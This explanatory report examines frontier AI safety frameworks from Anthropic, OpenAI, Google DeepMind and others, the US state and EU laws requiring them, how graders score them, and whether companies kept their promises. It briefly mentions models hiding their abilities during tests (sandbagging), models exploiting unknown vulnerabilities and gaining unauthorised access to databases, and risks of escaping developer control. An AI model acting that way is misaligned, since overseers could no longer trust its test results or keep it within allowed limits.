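# Judging frontier AI safety frameworks before the risks they govern materialise

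## What is a frontier AI safety framework, and what does it mean to judge one in advance?

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it will keep severe risks from its most capable models at an acceptable level. These risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks on infrastructure, or escaping its developer's control. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Policy. Much of the content concerns models that do not exist yet. A company promises to act in a certain way if a future model has a certain ability, and judging the framework in advance means deciding what that promise is worth before anyone can see the result.

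METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept of a frontier AI safety framework in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first to September of that year. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish one under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published nothing by then: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered on-device AI.

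### What a framework contains

Most frameworks start from a short list of risk categories. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up the development of every other capability. Some companies add large-scale manipulation of people, or models that deceive their developers about their goals. For each category, the company describes a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework requires action.

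Developers test a model to see how its abilities compare with the threshold. For the biological category, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with uplift trials, which measure how much access to a model helps novices. It also tested how well the model could automate acquiring a pathogen and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions. Such tests can understate a model's abilities if the testers prompt it badly or give it poor tools, so in seven of the twelve frameworks, developers state that they intend to draw out the model's full capabilities.

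Safeguards are the measures that lower the risk once a model is capable enough to need them. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without restriction. Others limit what users can do with the model, through filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring, or restricted access. The rest of a framework covers who judges the test results, when the company must hold back a release or stop development, who checks the work, and how the company may change the document.

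Not every framework has every part. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight, while all twelve had something on accountability and on updating the policy.

### One commitment from trigger to action

Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments, in which the company commits to a stated action if a model reaches a stated capability. OpenAI's commitment on biological and chemical weapons, in Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, is a good example.

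OpenAI begins with a threat model, an account of how a particular ability could lead to severe harm, which its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves. OpenAI then uses the threat model to set a threshold. A model counts as "High" if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI compares this with what the same novices could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. If the baseline were current tools instead, the threshold would rise as rival models improved.

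OpenAI then tests the model. If the results put it at High, the company must have appropriate security controls in place while development continues, and it may not deploy the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A further threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the whole engineering process through connected equipment without human intervention. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of such a model, whether or not it plans a release.

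Applying the rule depends mainly on judging whether the help is "meaningful" and whether the remaining risk is small enough. Test scores inform both judgements but don't settle them. OpenAI once described pre-safeguard versions of its deep research system as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which is close to triggering the rule but does not trigger it.

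*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) grades the twelve frameworks against a stricter version of the same idea. In that version, a company first states its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. It then pairs a key risk indicator, a measurable proxy for the level of risk, with a key control indicator, a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own threshold, and the company must show by risk modelling that this keeps the remaining risk below the tolerance. If the company cannot reach the control threshold, it pauses development or deployment. OpenAI's commitment has the same if-then structure but uses verbal descriptions where the stricter version requires measurable quantities.

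### What the law requires

Frameworks began as voluntary documents, but for the largest companies they are now legally required, or soon will be. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since followed its model. All three laws require a framework from each "large frontier developer", a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

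AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires such a company to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten matters, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, the response to incidents, and risks from the company's internal use of its own models. The law targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve assistance with weapons, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a loss of control. The company must review the framework every year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change.

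New York's RAISE Act covers the same ten matters, but the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the 2026 amendment cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first offence and from $30 million to $3 million for any later one.

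Illinois went further than either with SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor sees material that the company has redacted from its public documents. The audit report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

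In the European Union, the duty comes from the AI Act. A company can meet it by signing the Code of Practice, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that there are other ways to comply. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter applies only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The Next Web's "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (August 2026) gives the maximum fine under the Act.

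| Law | Framework duty | Outside check | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Company describes how it uses third parties | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Company describes how it uses third parties | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 1, 2028 | Annual independent audit, also from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
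| EU AI Act, with the Code as one route | In force; enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Commission can evaluate models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a company that fails to comply with its own framework commits a violation, so an attorney general can sue over what was a voluntary promise. The penalties are modest. California's maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Stelling and colleagues call the meaning of a violation under SB 53 legally unclear, and vague wording makes it even harder to tell when a company has broken its framework. The state laws specify which topics a framework must cover but leave the level of caution to the company, so a company that promises less can comply more easily.

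### Why not wait and see?

Safety policies are usually judged by their results, and aviation and nuclear power improved largely by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI companies can rely on the same process. Some harms could be irreversible or global, leaving no second chance, and capabilities may improve faster than safeguards. A sufficiently advanced model might also conceal its abilities during testing (known as sandbagging), which would make warning signs unreliable.

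Catastrophes are also rare, which makes it hard to judge frameworks by their results. Suppose, with invented figures, that one company's framework leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe each year and another's leaves 0.2%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.98^10, or about 82%, for the first company and 0.998^10, or about 98%, for the second. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore only 1.2 times as likely under a framework that is ten times safer. Nobody could rank the two companies with any confidence from their records, and the oldest real framework is little more than three years old.

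Smaller incidents supply some evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, notes that models have already found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which rules that come too early may entrench methods that do not work, while delay may leave society exposed. SB 53 is partly an attempt to get better evidence from the companies in the meantime.

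Judging a framework early is difficult partly because the capability is unknown. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or on which safeguards will then be necessary. It recommends instead that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. This may be honest, but it gives an outside reader less to check. Stelling and colleagues found similar gaps across the industry, with companies using phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for decisions as large as pausing development. They acknowledge that such discretion may be pragmatic while the technology is so uncertain.

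A company can also rewrite its framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. The February 2026 version changed the central promise. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The current one separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. A high rating given to the 2025 version for its unconditional promise would have been out of date within a year.

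A framework should change as knowledge improves, but it can be hard to tell whether a revision improves the framework or weakens its commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. California's 30-day rule should make such changes easier to spot, although the statute does not forbid a company from weakening its framework, provided it publishes the change and gives a reason.

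### Four conditions

An advance assessment is a judgement of a framework made before the capability or harm it covers has appeared. It is a forecast, and it helps to be exact about what it forecasts. For a commitment to protect anyone, four conditions have to hold. The division is a working device and comes from no company's framework or regulator's rules. Applied to OpenAI's biological commitment, it looks like this:

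1. **The promise is still in force when it is needed.** On the day a model reaches High, the bar on deploying it without adequate safeguards remains in the text.
2. **The company recognises the threshold in time.** Its tests reveal how much the model helps novices before the release and not after it.
3. **The company does what it said.** It holds the model back until the safeguards are ready, even if a competitor is about to launch.
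4. **What it said is enough.** The filters and security measures really do stop people from using the model to build a weapon.

A failure on any one of these defeats the commitment, which is why it is tempting to treat them as probabilities and multiply them.

These questions need different kinds of evidence. Whether a promise stays in place, whether a company notices that a model has crossed a threshold, and whether it then acts are mostly questions about behaviour. Organisations in other industries have faced versions of them under other pressures, and their records can inform a forecast. Noticing is partly a technical matter, since a model that hides its abilities could defeat an honest tester, but the company chooses how hard to look and how early to start. Whether the safeguards would be enough depends on a technology that nobody has yet been able to examine, so a company's good conduct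 cannot settle that question. The state laws have a similar limit. They penalise a company for breaking its own framework, and Illinois will send in an auditor to check compliance, but none of them requires anyone to certify that following a framework faithfully would prevent the harm.

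## How have the frameworks been graded so far, and what do the grades measure?

Three groups have published grades that cover most of the leading AI companies, and Anthropic ranks first in all three. It received 34% from the research organisation SaferAI, 27% from the scorecard website AI Lab Watch (2025), and a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Only SaferAI graded the frameworks alone. The other two also counted factors such as published research, test results and harm done by existing products.

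### A rubric from 2024

The first general scheme for grading frameworks dates from a time when only four companies had published one. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, set out seven criteria in three categories:

- **Effectiveness:** would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? Graders look at its credibility (whether evidence links the measures to lower risk) and its robustness (whether it allows for error, for example through safety margins and backup measures).
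- **Adherence:** will the company follow it? The criteria are feasibility, compliance, and whether the staff responsible have enough resources and independence.
- **Assurance:** can outsiders confirm any of this? The criteria are transparency and external scrutiny.

Twenty-one indicators make the criteria more concrete. One is whether the staff who implement the framework are protected from interference by the product team. Graders give the framework a letter from A to F on each criterion. A C means that the framework satisfies the core of the criterion, with an effort "just short of commensurate with the stakes".

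Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways of assigning the letter grades. Independent experts, ideally more than 20, could fill in a survey. They could instead take part in a Delphi study, in which they grade alone, discuss their reasons in a workshop and then revise their grades. Or a company could let auditors see confidential documents and interview staff. Audits are slow and depend on the company's cooperation, but Alaga and colleagues consider them particularly useful for grading credibility, feasibility, compliance and staff independence. These four of the seven criteria cover most of what determines whether a framework will work, and they are hard to grade from the published text alone.

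The rubric sensibly has no overall grade, because an average could hide a failure on effectiveness. If an A is worth 5 points and an F is worth 0, a framework with an F on both effectiveness criteria and an A on the other five would average 3.6, roughly a B, although nobody would have grounds to think it reduced risk. Alaga and colleagues suggest multiplying the scores for the three categories instead, so that a very low score in one greatly lowers the overall score. They also propose a weight for each category, but in a product the weights multiply every framework's score by the same constant and cannot change the ranking. A grader who thinks effectiveness matters most would have to raise the effectiveness score to a power greater than 1.

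The rubric barely covers the first of the four conditions, that a promise is still in force when it is needed. Graders give credit for regular revision, which is sensible while knowledge is improving, but no indicator addresses the chance that a revision will remove the promise. The paper's sample grades are for five invented frameworks, so they don't show how real ones would have scored.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

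In a SaferAI study revised in March 2026, Stelling and colleagues graded all twelve frameworks that companies had published under the Seoul commitments. They adapted their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them (including setting a tolerance and thresholds), treating them with safeguards, and governance.

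Each framework receives a score of 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0% means the company does not mention the matter, 50% means it addresses the matter moderately but leaves important gaps, and 100% means its treatment is exemplary. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. The team published more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, so readers can see the basis for each score.

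To satisfy the criterion on risk tolerance, a company must clearly state a tolerance for each kind of risk, though it may do so in words rather than numbers. Meta received 75% because it lists the outcomes it must prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI received 50% because it gives a figure for misuse (more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but nothing for loss of control. Google DeepMind received 10% for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

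Any single score has little effect on the total. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), an earlier set of scores on SaferAI's criteria, gives the weights. This criterion makes up a third of the mark for defining a tolerance. That mark makes up 80% of the mark for setting a tolerance, which makes up 35% of the dimension, and the dimension makes up 25% of the total. The criterion therefore accounts for about 2.3% of the overall score. If SaferAI has kept the same weights, Meta's 75% adds about 1.8 points to its overall score and Google DeepMind's 10% adds about 0.2.

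| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
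| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best provisions combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The last row describes an imaginary framework that Stelling and colleagues built from the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. It scores 54%, three times the median, which suggests that companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. Copying could help most with governance, where at least one AI company has usually adopted the risk committees, internal audit and similar arrangements long used in banking and aviation. It would help less with analysis and evaluation, where the imaginary framework scores only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for setting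 a risk tolerance, or for measuring risk against it, may not exist yet.

Some gaps are industry-wide. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions). All twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

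Companies outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. Naver, for instance, received 90% for saying it would test its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. The leading developers might learn from such provisions. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that the other companies may have scored well because ambitious commitments are easier to publish when there is little pressure to carry them out.

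Anthropic's 34% is out of date because it applies to version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 at 50% on halting development, the joint highest in the industry, partly because of its unilateral commitment to pause. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment.

### What a high score can hide

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score whether a company makes a commitment, not the commitment's quality. A company can earn marks for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It can also earn marks for promising an outside audit, even if it then hires an auditor with too little expertise or independence. To find such faults, graders would need internal documents and data on how well the safeguards perform.

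They also grade only the written text. A company that manages risk well but writes little about it will score too low, and one that writes detailed commitments but ignores them will score too high. Stelling and colleagues say that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent auditing. Their scores therefore measure how clear and complete a company's promises are. This is useful because nobody can check a vague promise, but it is only indirect evidence of whether the promise will last, whether the company will keep it, or whether keeping it would be enough.

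SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, and then ranked it third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in their footnotes. G42 received 90% for its risk committee, for its annual external audits and for its channels for reporting concerns. SaferAI's advice may have produced a better framework, and there is no sign that the graders favoured it. But an adviser who knows the marking scheme can also help a company write what earns high marks. Separating the two explanations would require a score from a grader who had no part in the drafting.

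A score may also depend on who gives it. Reviewers in the SaferAI study checked their colleagues' scores instead of grading the frameworks separately, so the process could not show how much independent graders would differ. Meta's score for analysis and evaluation fell from 36% in July 2025 to 27% in March 2026. Stelling and colleagues list only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their frameworks during the analysis, so the fall probably came from a change in the grading. Differences of one or two points between companies should not carry much weight.

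### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies in its summer 2026 index. The index uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents, and five of the companies also answered a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then assigned the grades. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

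Each expert graded domains in their own area and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the domains. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between a B and a D.

Anthropic's C+ was the highest overall grade, followed by a C for OpenAI and for Google DeepMind. Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Small changes in score can change a grade. OpenAI had a C+ in the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), but fell to a C when its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the overall grades, although safety frameworks are only one of the six domains behind them.

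In the safety frameworks domain, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. DeepSeek and Mistral, which have no framework, received an F. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also have no framework, but they received a D- because reviewers gave some credit for dedicated safety teams. Even in this domain, the grades reflect more than the framework documents.

The experts' comments overlap heavily with SaferAI's findings. They complained that thresholds are rarely quantitative, that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind has the authority to stop a release. The overlap is unsurprising because SaferAI supplied the indicators for this domain and much of the evidence, and the experts did the scoring. Both graders ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate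 investigations would give.

The Future of Life Institute has graded frameworks in this way several times, so readers can compare grades as the documents change. Anthropic got a C in the summer edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a C+ that winter and a B- in summer 2026. The last rise came after the company had given up its unilateral pause commitment, and one reviewer for that edition wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel still judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with defined risk tiers and outside review of the company's risk reports. Readers can't tell from a single letter grade whether a framework has gained detail while its central promise has weakened.

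Google DeepMind issued version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025, and its grade from the institute rose from D+ in the summer edition to C+ in the winter one. Stelling and colleagues, however, marked the same revision down on several criteria. Google DeepMind had replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI research, and allowed itself to consider competitors' risks when deciding on a release. It had also extended the framework to new risks, which may explain part of the institute's higher grade. Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades also rose between those two editions, though by less, so the panel may have become a little more generous.

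### Why Meta beats Google DeepMind on one list and not on others

AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who described it as unfunded and unaffiliated in the launch post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*. Its scorecard lists actions that companies could take to make AI safer and scores how far each company has taken them. Risk assessment, which covers testing models for dangerous capabilities, has the largest weight, at 27%. Preventing models from scheming against their developers has 21%, and supporting safety research has 14%. The rest goes to preventing misuse, preparing for extreme security, sharing information about risks, and planning.

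| Company | Stelling and colleagues, March 2026 | Future of Life Institute, frameworks only, summer 2026 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 27% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 5% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | D | 3% |

Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking and 16 points behind in AI Lab Watch's. Two categories account for about 70% of the 16-point gap. In risk assessment, which has a weight of 27%, Google DeepMind scores 29% and Meta 1%, a difference of 7.6 points in the overall score. In support for safety research they score 56% and 28%, which adds another 3.9 points. Both categories mainly measure what a company has done, so a promise to test future models more carefully would not by itself earn much in either. Stein-Perlman collected such promises on a separate page, AI Lab Watch's *AI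 companies' commitments*, and described it there as unconnected to the scorecard.

SaferAI's researchers read only the frameworks, not model reports or published research. Meta does comparatively well in their assessment. It describes concrete scenarios for how a model could cause a catastrophe and makes more detailed commitments about monitoring models after release than Google DeepMind, which relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues conclude that the assessments complement each other because they measure different things.

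That explains AI Lab Watch's result, but only part of the Future of Life Institute's. In the institute's frameworks domain, experts used SaferAI's own indicators and still placed Google DeepMind above Meta, by a full letter in winter 2025 and by one step in summer 2026. Both companies had updated their frameworks by the later date, which may explain some of the difference, and weighting could explain more. On SaferAI's figures, Google DeepMind leads by seven points in risk treatment, while Meta leads by one, six and three points in the other three dimensions. With equal weights, Meta comes out ahead by less than a point. If risk treatment counted for a little over a third of the total instead of a quarter, Google DeepMind would come out ahead. An expert who cares more about safeguards than about well-described scenarios could therefore accept all of SaferAI's scores and still rank Google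 DeepMind first.

No grader has shown that one set of weights is right. Stein-Perlman calls AI Lab Watch's scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and admitted in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) to not feeling "great about the numbers". One reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman defended the figures as much better than nothing. They probably are for finding out where companies differ, but they don't estimate how likely a company is to prevent a disaster.

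### Have the graders checked their grades against conduct?

None of these graders has published a test of predictive validity, which is whether grades given in advance match what happens later. Stelling and colleagues mention individual cases in which a company departed from its framework, but leave the link between strong commitments and actual practice to future work. The Future of Life Institute does grade conduct, for instance on whistleblowing and on harm from existing products, but it averages those grades with the one for frameworks and has not used them to test whether companies with better frameworks went on to behave better. Alaga and colleagues had no real grades to test.

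In December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared the top grade for frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's winter edition. Two months later, Anthropic withdrew its unilateral pause commitment. A good grade therefore did not ensure that the framework's most important commitment would last until the next edition, though one case cannot show whether companies with poorly graded frameworks drop their commitments sooner.

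With only twelve companies, it would be hard to test whether SaferAI's scores predict how well companies later keep their commitments. The correlation between the companies' rankings on these two measures would have to reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could easily miss a weaker but still useful relationship. Eight of the twelve scores also lie between 8% and 20%, where small differences in grading can change a company's rank. The most important conduct is what a company does when a model reaches a threshold, and this is observable only at companies whose models have reached one.

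## Have AI companies done what their frameworks said?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both released models that they treated as having reached a capability threshold, and the deadline for the Seoul signatories to publish a framework passed in February 2025, so there is now a short record to examine. Companies have usually put in place the safeguards they promised. They have been less reliable about reporting and deadlines, and Anthropic rewrote several promises before they were due.

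### Publishing a framework

The Seoul signatories agreed to publish their frameworks before the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, as ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes. Anthropic had published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. Nine more companies followed, several in the week of the deadline. METR had counted all twelve by March 2025, and no other signatory published one that year.

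Besides publishing a document, the signatories agreed to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below it. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not met every part of the commitment. xAI had published only a draft, in which it promised a final version within three months, but the final version took six.

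### Testing and reporting

On the page where it has logged changes to its policy since 2023, Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had fallen short of its own requirements in four ways:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit.
- It left basic techniques out of some tests, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
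- In one domain, it had not designed its tests to provide the required safety buffer, which was supposed to give warning of a dangerous ability well before a model acquired it.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The three-day delay probably made no difference, but weak testing is more serious because it can hide that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic responded to the delay by extending the interval to six months, which it said would avoid rushed work. Outsiders know about these lapses only because Anthropic reported them.

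In 2025, critics accused three other companies of releasing models without the safety information they owed the public. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card, a short report on a model's testing and limits, about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it had honoured them and that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, its name for such a report, saying that the model was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not publish a model card until August. Researchers at rival companies criticised the delay. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results.

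These disputes are hard to settle because the Seoul signatories promised transparency without agreeing on a deadline or a format. If they had promised a report on the day of release for every model open to the public, including experimental ones, there would have been little to dispute.

### Switching on safeguards

Anthropic's earlier policy grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, included filters and monitoring against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as stronger security for model weights. Anthropic activated it as a precaution on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, though it had not established that it could.

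This is good evidence that an if-then commitment can change what a company does. Anthropic had published a non-binding plan for the safeguards seven months earlier, with access controls, real-time filters, later monitoring of conversations, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), a public list of safety goals, credits the policy with helping departments across the company coordinate on this work.

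However, on May 14, eight days before the activation, Anthropic made the security half of the promise easier to keep by amending a footnote on which attackers the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, which Anthropic called a minor revision. The change may have reflected a realistic view of what the company could defend against, but Anthropic met a lower standard than the one in force at the start of the month.

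Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argues that Anthropic had also abandoned an older promise by then. In 2023, the company had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, before it had models that required ASL-3. Anthropic discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but did not highlight it on the page that lists the policy's versions.

Anthropic also disclosed that its new filters had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that this raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also corrected its risk assessment for February 2026 from "very low" to "low", and said that finding this gap made other unknown gaps more likely.

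OpenAI first treated a model as High for biological and chemical risk in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. Like Anthropic, it acted as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model would help a novice cause severe harm, and it activated the associated safeguards. It gave its first High rating for cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* (2026). OpenAI introduced a trusted access scheme alongside the model.

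The watchdog behind the Seoul tracker alleged that this release violated OpenAI's framework and therefore California's SB 53. It argued that a High cybersecurity rating also required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that these were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows that a company can benefit from unclear wording even when its framework has legal force.

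### How many promises were kept?

The table below covers only promises that have fallen due, and compares what the company did with the wording of the promise. A promise is "kept" if the company did what it said on time, "late" if it did so afterwards, and "broken" if it didn't do so. It is "changed first" if the company rewrote or withdrew it before having to act on it, and "disputed" if the wording allows more than one reading and the company, or someone speaking for it, rejects the critics' reading.

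| Date | Promise | What happened | Verdict | Objections to the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic: test every three months | Finished three days late | Late | None from Anthropic, which reported it |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic: draw out models' full abilities in tests | Some tests lacked basic techniques | Broken | Anthropic considers the risk low |
| Feb 2025 | Twelve Seoul signatories: publish a framework | All had published by March, xAI only in draft | Kept | The Midas Project finds some incomplete |
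| Feb 2025 | Eight other signatories: publish a framework | None had a full one by December 2025 | Broken | IBM and Samsung can point to narrower documents |
| Mar 2025 | Google: be transparent about safety work | Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card came three weeks after release | Disputed | Google says the release was experimental |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI: be transparent about safety work | No system card for GPT-4.1 | Disputed | OpenAI says it was not a frontier model |
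| May 2025 | xAI: finish its framework within three months | Finished in August | Late | None found |
| May 2025 | Anthropic: define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 | Dropped from the policy | Changed first | Obsolete calls the promise abandoned |
| May 2025 | Anthropic: apply ASL-3 safeguards to models that need them | Activated at release, with a later gap for contractors | Kept | Critics could count the gap as a breach |
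| May 2025 | Anthropic: secure weights against most insiders | Narrowed eight days before activation | Changed first | Anthropic calls the change minor |
| Jul 2025 | xAI: be transparent about safety work | No model card for Grok 4 until August | Disputed | An adviser says xAI had run the tests |
| Jul 2025 | OpenAI: apply safeguards to a model rated High for biology | Activated at release | Kept | None found |
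| Feb 2026 | OpenAI: apply safeguards to a model rated High for cybersecurity | Released without some that critics say were necessary | Disputed | OpenAI says they did not apply |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic: pause alone if necessary | Withdrawn in version 3.0 | Changed first | Anthropic says a lone pause could make the world less safe |

Three of the fourteen entries count as kept. The total rises to six for anyone who considers an openly announced change legitimate, because Anthropic changed three of the other commitments beforehand. Neither figure is a base rate for the industry, because one entry covers twelve companies and others cover a single test. The selection is also biased against companies that disclose more. Anthropic accounts for six entries, partly because it publishes so much about its own conduct.

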